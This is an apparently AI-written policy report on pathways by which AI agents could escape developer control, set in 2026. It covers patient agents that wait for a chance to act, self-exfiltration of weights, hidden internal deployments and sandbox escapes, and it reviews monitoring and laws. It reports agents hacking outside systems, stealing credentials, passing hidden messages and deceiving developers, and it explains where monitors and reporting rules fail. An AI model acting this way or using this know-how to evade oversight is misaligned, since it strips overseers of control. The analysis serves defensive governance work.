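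The experts estimated about a 17% chance that misalignment would cause a catastrophe in the five years to late 2030 if nobody takes further precautions, and 9% if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones. For dangerous capabilities, the figures were 21.5% and 12%. This category includes AI that spreads copies of itself, but also AI that is good at persuasion or at designing weapons, whether the harm comes from the AI, an accident or a malicious person. These estimates therefore cannot yield a separate figure for self-exfiltration.

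The two surveys do not fit together well. A disaster that kills 50 people is much easier to bring about than one that kills a million, and the institute's question covered every way AI might cause it. Its experts' 16% should therefore be well above the Delphi panel's figure for misalignment alone, yet it is slightly lower. The Delphi definition includes intangible harms, which the institute's question left out. The panel's figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can pull up. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is about 11% and the median is 2%. Each panel expert also estimated only risks within their own field, and people may specialise in a risk because they already think it is large.

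Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn against combining the 24 risks into a single chance of at least one catastrophe. They also compared their results with forecasting tournaments, which gave 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The tournaments used a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, so part of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from how the questions were worded.

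Differences in how questions are worded cannot explain all the disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed and had them work on the same question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

Past accuracy has not settled whether to believe superforecasters or experts. As Hadshar recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on them. A clear difference in accuracy might not have helped much either, since skill at predicting events two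 years away does not necessarily carry over to unprecedented ones.

Experts also disagree about whether warning shots would make people safer. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute built trees of forecasts to find which early events should most change people's estimates of long-run risk. One such event was a warning shot in which AI takes over administrative power without necessarily killing anyone. The experts' forecasts did not show risk falling after this event, as it might if the warning prompted people to act. They may have thought that the response would be weak or that people would struggle to recover. The result may also have been due to chance, since each branch had only four to six experts. In the earlier project with 22 participants, the concerned group expected lower risk after warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage.

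Forecasting websites ask narrower questions, which come closer to the pathways but attract few forecasters:

- **Containment failures.** Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) drew 14 forecasters. Their median date was July 2028, and half of the probability lay between January 2027 and May 2030. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, a year before that range began.
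- **Theft of weights.** In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, which asks whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's weights during the Hugging Face incident.
- **Self-replication.** On Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, where people bet play money, 17 traders in early 2025 put the chance at 82% that an AI would copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030, without continued human control.
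- **Costly loss of control.** In May 2026, 26 traders gave a 25% chance on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over…*, which set a threshold of $100 million in damage during 2026.

The meaning of these numbers depends on how each question is worded. The 7% is the chance of a confirmed theft. If investigators had only an even chance of finding and announcing a real theft by the deadline, the same forecast would imply a 14% chance that one happened. The 82% covers cases such as a criminal releasing a self-copying open-weight model, so it is not the chance that a company's best model will escape. The question about costly incidents defines loss of control so broadly that an ordinary malfunction might qualify.

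Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The two large surveys closed before the disclosures of July 2026, as did *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders from the Institute for Security and Technology. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months, and was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

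### The pathways side by side

The table marks each judgement according to whether it rests mainly on data or on argument.

| Pathway | Likelihood | Severity | Visibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting until success is likely | Agents have delayed for hours (data). Months of patience are a prediction (argument) | Possibly the highest, because the first attempt would probably succeed (argument) | Almost none before the attempt (argument) | Poor: tests of self-prediction on other tasks, plus theory |
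| Self-exfiltration | Fast-rising success against easy targets (data). Low for now against good security (argument) | High, because copies are hard to track down (argument) | A very large transfer (data on file sizes), if someone is watching | Fair on ability, poor on motive and real defences |
| Internal rogue deployment | Small ones plausible since early 2026 (data from four companies). Lasting ones uncertain (argument) | Anything from one hidden copy to control of the company (argument) | Low, since no outsider would report it (argument) | Fair but ageing: one voluntary study and its tests |
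| Frequent containment failures | Several in 2026, during training or tests (data). Rate in ordinary use unknown | Limited so far, mainly stolen credentials and data (data) | High eventually, but testers took up to seven months to notice (data) | Good on whether and how they happen, poor on how often |

Only the row for containment failures contains data on severity, because no other pathway has a public record of consequences. That record may be a poor guide to later cases, since an agent that gets out could do more damage as its abilities grow.

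Visibility also affects how people read the likelihood column. Pathways with many traces get definite numbers, while hidden ones get words such as "unknown" and "uncertain", which readers can easily mistake for "unlikely".

A pathway's urgency depends on how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three serious containment failures a year and a 2% annual chance of self-exfiltration. The two carry equal expected harm if one self-exfiltration does 150 times as much damage as one containment failure. An uncontrolled copy could easily do more damage than that if it caused a disaster, but a copy that soon ran out of money might do less harm than the attack on Hugging Face.

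## What each pathway asks of monitoring and governance

A developer can count sandbox escapes and respond to each one, but an agent that waits for an opportunity causes no incidents while it waits. The pathways therefore need different monitoring and rules, although a few measures help with all of them.

Two sets of rules already apply to the largest developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KPMG. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, explains how to meet those duties. Samwald,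 Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the work on its safety chapter.

### Patient agents

A monitor that looks for harmful actions finds nothing while a patient agent waits, so most evidence about the agent's motives has to come from before the developer deploys it.

Training records hold some of this evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to search a model's training data for earlier episodes of similar misbehaviour. Researchers could also remove parts of the data, retrain the model and see if the behaviour disappears. METR proposes this for models that have caused a serious incident, but the same search would be useful for other models too. Much of a model's training happens before it is capable enough to hide anything, so the early records may show aims that the finished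 model conceals, though they would not show aims that first appear during deployment.

Developers can also track how well each new model judges its own chances of success. These tests need tasks near the limit of the model's abilities. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the model is well calibrated, so a company whose safety case rests on the absence of incidents should look for other evidence when calibration improves.

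A rule that applies only after an incident will not catch an agent that waits to act, so the useful rules require evidence in advance. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how they review the risks before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The law does not specifically require evidence about motives or self-judgment, though a developer could include both.

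A published framework is useful only if the developer follows it. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the missing assessments matter most for patient agents, because no later incident is likely to reveal the same information in time.

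### Self-exfiltration

People first designed protections for model weights to stop human thieves. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal groups and insiders, and the highest should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An agent that works on its developer's systems most resembles an insider, but the next model may be a much better hacker, so a company's defences can become inadequate even if the company doesn't weaken them.

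The leading developers are hard to place on this scale from what they have made public. Anthropic and OpenAI apply a two-person rule to their weights, which is a sensible protection against insiders. But in July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read hundreds of the company's secrets. This suggests that parts of its research systems would not have stopped a skilled insider, however well the weights themselves were protected.

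The most dependable way to detect an agent copying out its weights is to measure how much data leaves the company, because that doesn't require working out what the agent intends. The company should cap that amount, enforce the cap with equipment its agents do not administer, and have people approve any exceptions for research. An agent that takes only its harness and notes would stay under the cap, so to find it the company has to check which accounts send requests to the model and who is behind them.

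Outside the company, the search would be easier if the authorities knew who was running large groups of AI chips. But a register limited to computers big enough to train a leading model would miss the much smaller ones that could run a stolen copy. The hypothetical 5-terabyte model needs 63 H100s to run, and even at full speed those chips would take about 50 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold would cover these smaller computers, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses.

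SB 53 is stronger on preventing the theft of model weights than on reporting it. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from transfer by "internal or external parties", a phrase broad enough to include an AI agent. But the theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could discover that its best model had copied itself to an unknown computer and have no duty to report it, unless another part of the definition applied.

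European rules fit this pathway better. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insiders include sandboxes meant to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration and checks for tampering with training data. Companies also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of a leading model's weights would presumably qualify. But five days is slow, since each copy in Palisade Research's experiment needed 30 to 60 minutes to make another. A useful alert would have to reach hosting companies in several countries within hours.

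### Internal rogue deployments

A developer can look for hidden agents by comparing the work its chips do with a list of approved jobs, and closer checks can find smaller deployments. Suppose a company has a million H100s and can account for 99% of their use. It would easily notice Greenblatt's worst case, in which agents secretly use a quarter of the chips. But the unexplained 1% is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to run about 160 copies of the 5-terabyte model. To find the small deployments that METR considered plausible, the company would have to account for individual jobs, including short ones, and keep the records where agents cannot change them.

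Outside assessors can check whether the company does this, but so far they depend on its cooperation. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to tell readers that the company had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Readers could see that evidence was missing but could not judge it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial concern, and also a reason to have some assessments done by officials who can see everything and are bound to secrecy.

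Independent evaluators' access may be improving. Jurkovic and colleagues expect later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports to have different terms from their own review, because the company has since announced deeper access for such evaluators.

SB 53 has provisions that suit this pathway. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Because these are confidential, companies have less reason to leave out embarrassing details, but they still write the summaries themselves.

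The other provision requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception is reportable even if no one is hurt, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. Of the incidents SB 53 covers, this comes closest to an internal rogue deployment, but the developer has to find the deployment before it can report it.

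SB 53's public reports are less helpful. A developer must publish one when it deploys a new model, and the law defines deployment as making the model available to outsiders, unless that access is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only the company's own staff use may never require a public report, even if it does much of the company's research. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, according to KPMG. These audits check compliance, so how much they reveal about hidden agents will depend on what the company has committed to look for.

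### Frequent containment failures

Containment failures leave traces as they happen, so live monitoring can limit the damage. Monitoring is difficult, though, because real incidents are rare compared with harmless runs.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. At Anthropic's rate of one incident per 47,000 runs, a million runs contain about 21 incidents. The monitor catches 17 of these and misses four. It also flags about 1,000 harmless runs, so staff receive about 1,017 alerts, and about one in 60 is real. At half an hour per alert, reading them all would take one person about 13 weeks.

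Catching every incident would barely change the proportion of alerts that are real, since there would be 21 real alerts among 1,021. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs, 17 of 117 alerts would be real, or about one in seven. A second check could have a similar effect. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would see about 15 real alerts among 65. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same AI model.

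The same monitor's alerts would be far more reliable where incidents are common. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, about 8% of runs involved unsanctioned actions, so nearly every alert would be real. Developers should therefore watch their riskiest tests most closely. For much rarer events, the monitor would be almost useless. If an agent tried to steal its weights once in ten million runs, the monitor would raise about 12,500 false alarms for each attempt it caught. This is another reason to rely on data limits against theft.

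An alert also has to lead to action. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful message, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

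Automatic stops are a good idea even though most alerts are false. In the example above, pausing every flagged run would interrupt only about one harmless run in 1,000, and staff could restart it after a quick look. The September incident suggests that developers should test the stopping mechanism as regularly as they test the monitor.

#### Reports and investigations

Aviation authorities collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents because the same faults often cause both. For AI, this would mean reporting sandbox escapes that did no damage. OpenAI's agents were using a package server as a message board two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A report at that point might have brought in people who understood the importance of this behavior.

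A report establishes that something happened, and an investigation has to find out why. METR wants companies to log all incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. These investigations would ask:

- which models and safeguards were involved, and how the agent's reasoning changed as it went along
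- whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour
- whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By this standard, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by Wijk and colleagues was narrow, since its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Some critics want a body as independent as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law that compels companies to cooperate once an incident is serious enough.

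#### Warning levels

A shared scale can help people compare incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) uses a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, in which the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. The paper distinguishes between "indicators", worrying kinds of behaviour such as deception or acquiring resources without permission, and "indications", documented cases of such behaviour.

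The institute rated the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2. Incidents reach this level when they move from a test environment to real systems and several cases show the same indicator, which here was unauthorised acquisition of resources. The institute also called for continuous monitoring and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain, because each organisation had published a different amount of detail.

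The scale is useful for visible incidents. A patient agent would remain at Level 0 until it acted, so a low level doesn't mean that such an agent is unlikely to exist.

### Giving agents less to work with

Monitoring is meant to catch an agent that misuses its access, but a developer can also give the agent less access to begin with. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) recommends limiting access. It argues that nobody yet knows which abilities or inclinations would lead to a loss of control, or at what level, so policymakers should start with things they can already restrict.

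The playbook covers three of these. Deployment context is the job an agent does and the setting it works in. Scanning old documents for an army is much less risky than helping to choose its targets. Affordances are the resources an agent can use, such as an email system or an internet connection. Permissions are what it may do with them, such as reading posts on a social network but not publishing any. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task. They also warn that advanced agents may manipulate people into granting more.

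For example, OpenAI's agents needed to download software from the company's package server, but their shared login also let them leave files there for one another. Download-only access might have prevented the first message board without making the agents less useful.

The limits apply to every agent, so a developer does not have to work out which ones are misaligned. This makes them one of the few defences that work against patient agents. However, Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the limits as agents become more useful, which is what a patient agent would be waiting for. The playbook classes AI research as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military, yet AI companies are handing more of their research to agents every month.

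Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. They consider it highly unlikely that the world would then avoid such a trigger forever. Arithmetic gives this some support, since a constant 2% annual risk compounds to 64% over 50 years, but the risk need not stay constant, and the playbook does not estimate it. Its practical advice holds either way. It recommends deciding in advance which uses are acceptable, testing agents against specific threats, and having emergency plans ready.

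### What existing and proposed rules would catch

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to the most visible failures of 2026. The state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Apart from the clause on deception, a critical safety incident under the law must involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

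The deadline is also less strict than it looks, because it runs from when a company discovers an incident, and a company that does not look for incidents will discover few. After discovery, the company has 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This would close the largest gap. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers attacks that could expose an outside organisation's confidential information. That includes the attack on Hugging Face but not cases where agents take over only OpenAI's own systems, as some did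 between July 13 and 19. The company separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems throughout development.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The law leaves companies to manage their own risks and gives the government means to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support this view, since the state's reporting system did not require the most useful evidence of the year.

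New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires faster reporting. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act also lets regulators write detailed rules. Its maximum penalty is $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of that revenue, so damage to its reputation probably matters more.

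The European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of those powers. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

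The threshold for reporting an incident is uncertain in Europe too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In another case, known as "RubyGems", a European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A company could reasonably be unsure whether to report a sandbox escape that did no obvious harm.

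#### Bills and shutdown powers

The US Congress had passed none of its main AI bills by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could catch a patient agent if the tests reveal its motives, but approval at release comes too late to stop a model that escapes during training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it is the best suited of the three to internal rogue deployments. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

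Other proposals concern the power to switch AI systems off. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, Newsom ordered California officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

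A shutdown power would help most with an internal deployment that the company has already found. It would also stop an agent that has moved its harness elsewhere but still depends on the developer's model. It would not reach a copy of the weights on an unknown computer, and nobody would use it against a patient agent that seemed to be behaving well. Experts also point out that a large model runs in many datacentres, set up so that no single fault can stop it, and that the developer may not control all of them.

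#### International proposals

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could help with containment failures and with finding escaped copies across borders. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Those checks could reach internal deployments if they covered unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union is also interested in a global agreement.

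| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Pathway it suits best | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | In force | Internal deployments that rely on deceiving the developer | Hacks and weight thefts that injure nobody |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | In force | Internal deployments | Anything the developer has not noticed |
| EU incident reports | In force, threshold unclear | Weight theft and serious hacks | Patient agents, and perhaps harmless escapes |
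| OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | Proposed | Containment failures that affect outsiders | As an incident report, attacks on the developer's own systems |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Patient agents, if tests reveal motives | Escapes before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Internal deployments | Patient agents that pass every test |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Internal deployments, once found | Copies on unknown computers |
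| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Containment failures | Incidents at companies that did not sign |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Internal deployments, if checks cover unreleased models | Depends on the terms |

### Do warning shots change policy?

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on whether visible failures make people act. Companies responded to them. OpenAI asked for a stricter law, and after the September incident it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. It still released new flagship models in mid-November.

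In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a broader, coordinated slowdown. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the signatories of their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some investors objected that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition or threaten open-source AI. The design of any slowdown should address both objections, but neither bears on whether the agents are under control.

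Governments have moved more slowly. Lawmakers introduced bills, regulators asked questions and countries signed a voluntary declaration, but the attack had not led to a binding federal law in the United States by early December. So far this looks more like the moderate increase in caution that the defender of the mutiny argument expected than the large increase Shah predicted. But five months is a short time for legislation, and the attack did limited damage.

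Sceptics doubt that even a much worse event would be enough to change policy. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have since invested surprisingly little in protection against the next pandemic. A warning is more likely to change policy if it is sudden and surprising, if people can see that AI caused it, and if a workable proposal is ready. People may get used to a series of incidents that are each slightly worse than the last. They may also respond to an AI cyberattack by buying more AI for defence, which would do little to slow the development of more capable agents.

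Incident reports could make some of these conditions more likely. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI made the connection, and Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the public might have had no warning about its agents. Lawmakers can also draft emergency measures before the next incident, so that they have a draft ready while the public is still paying attention.

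### Where the preparations compete

Developers have a limited number of people who understand these systems, and they tend to assign them to visible failures first. Verma notes that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents. Experts who are closing holes in sandboxes have less time to study agents' motives or look for hidden jobs. Sandbox work is necessary, but it produces results that managers can count, whereas research on patient agents may produce none for years.

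Some measures against one pathway make another harder to deal with. Researchers who study how a model acquired its aims need old checkpoints, and each copy they can load is another that someone could steal. OpenAI reduced the risk of theft by moving checkpoints into restricted storage, but this could also slow the research. A secure facility where approved researchers can study checkpoints but not remove them would serve both purposes, though less conveniently.

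A developer that finds an agent breaking out of sandboxes will want to train the behaviour away. If the training removes only the visible signs, there will be fewer incidents, but any agent that still misbehaves may be better at hiding it. Developers should keep a copy of the misbehaving model and investigate the cause before they retrain it. They should also keep some tests out of training, so that a good score on them is evidence that the behaviour is gone.

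Replacing suspect models quickly limits the time an agent has to prepare, but under the decision rule described earlier, it also gives a misaligned agent less reason to wait. The policy is worthwhile only if the defences are strong enough to catch an early attempt, so it makes sense to secure the weights and test the emergency stop before adopting it.

Detailed incident reports help other companies fix the same weaknesses, but they can also help attackers, and they may end up in future models' training data. Companies can give the full account to investigators and regulators and publish a version without the technical details. SB 53 already allows redactions for security if the developer explains their nature and keeps the full text for five years.

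A few measures help with every pathway. Restricting permissions leaves a patient agent with fewer opportunities, keeps most agents away from the weights, makes hidden jobs harder to start and limits the damage from a sandbox escape. Records that agents cannot alter are nearly as useful, because they can show how much data was sent out, which jobs ran and how an escape began, and they preserve the training history researchers need to study motives. Outside assessors with access to unreleased models can check whether the restrictions and records are as good as the developer believes. If a company can afford only a few improvements this year, it makes sense to start with these, because they remain useful even if it has misjudged which pathway is most likely.
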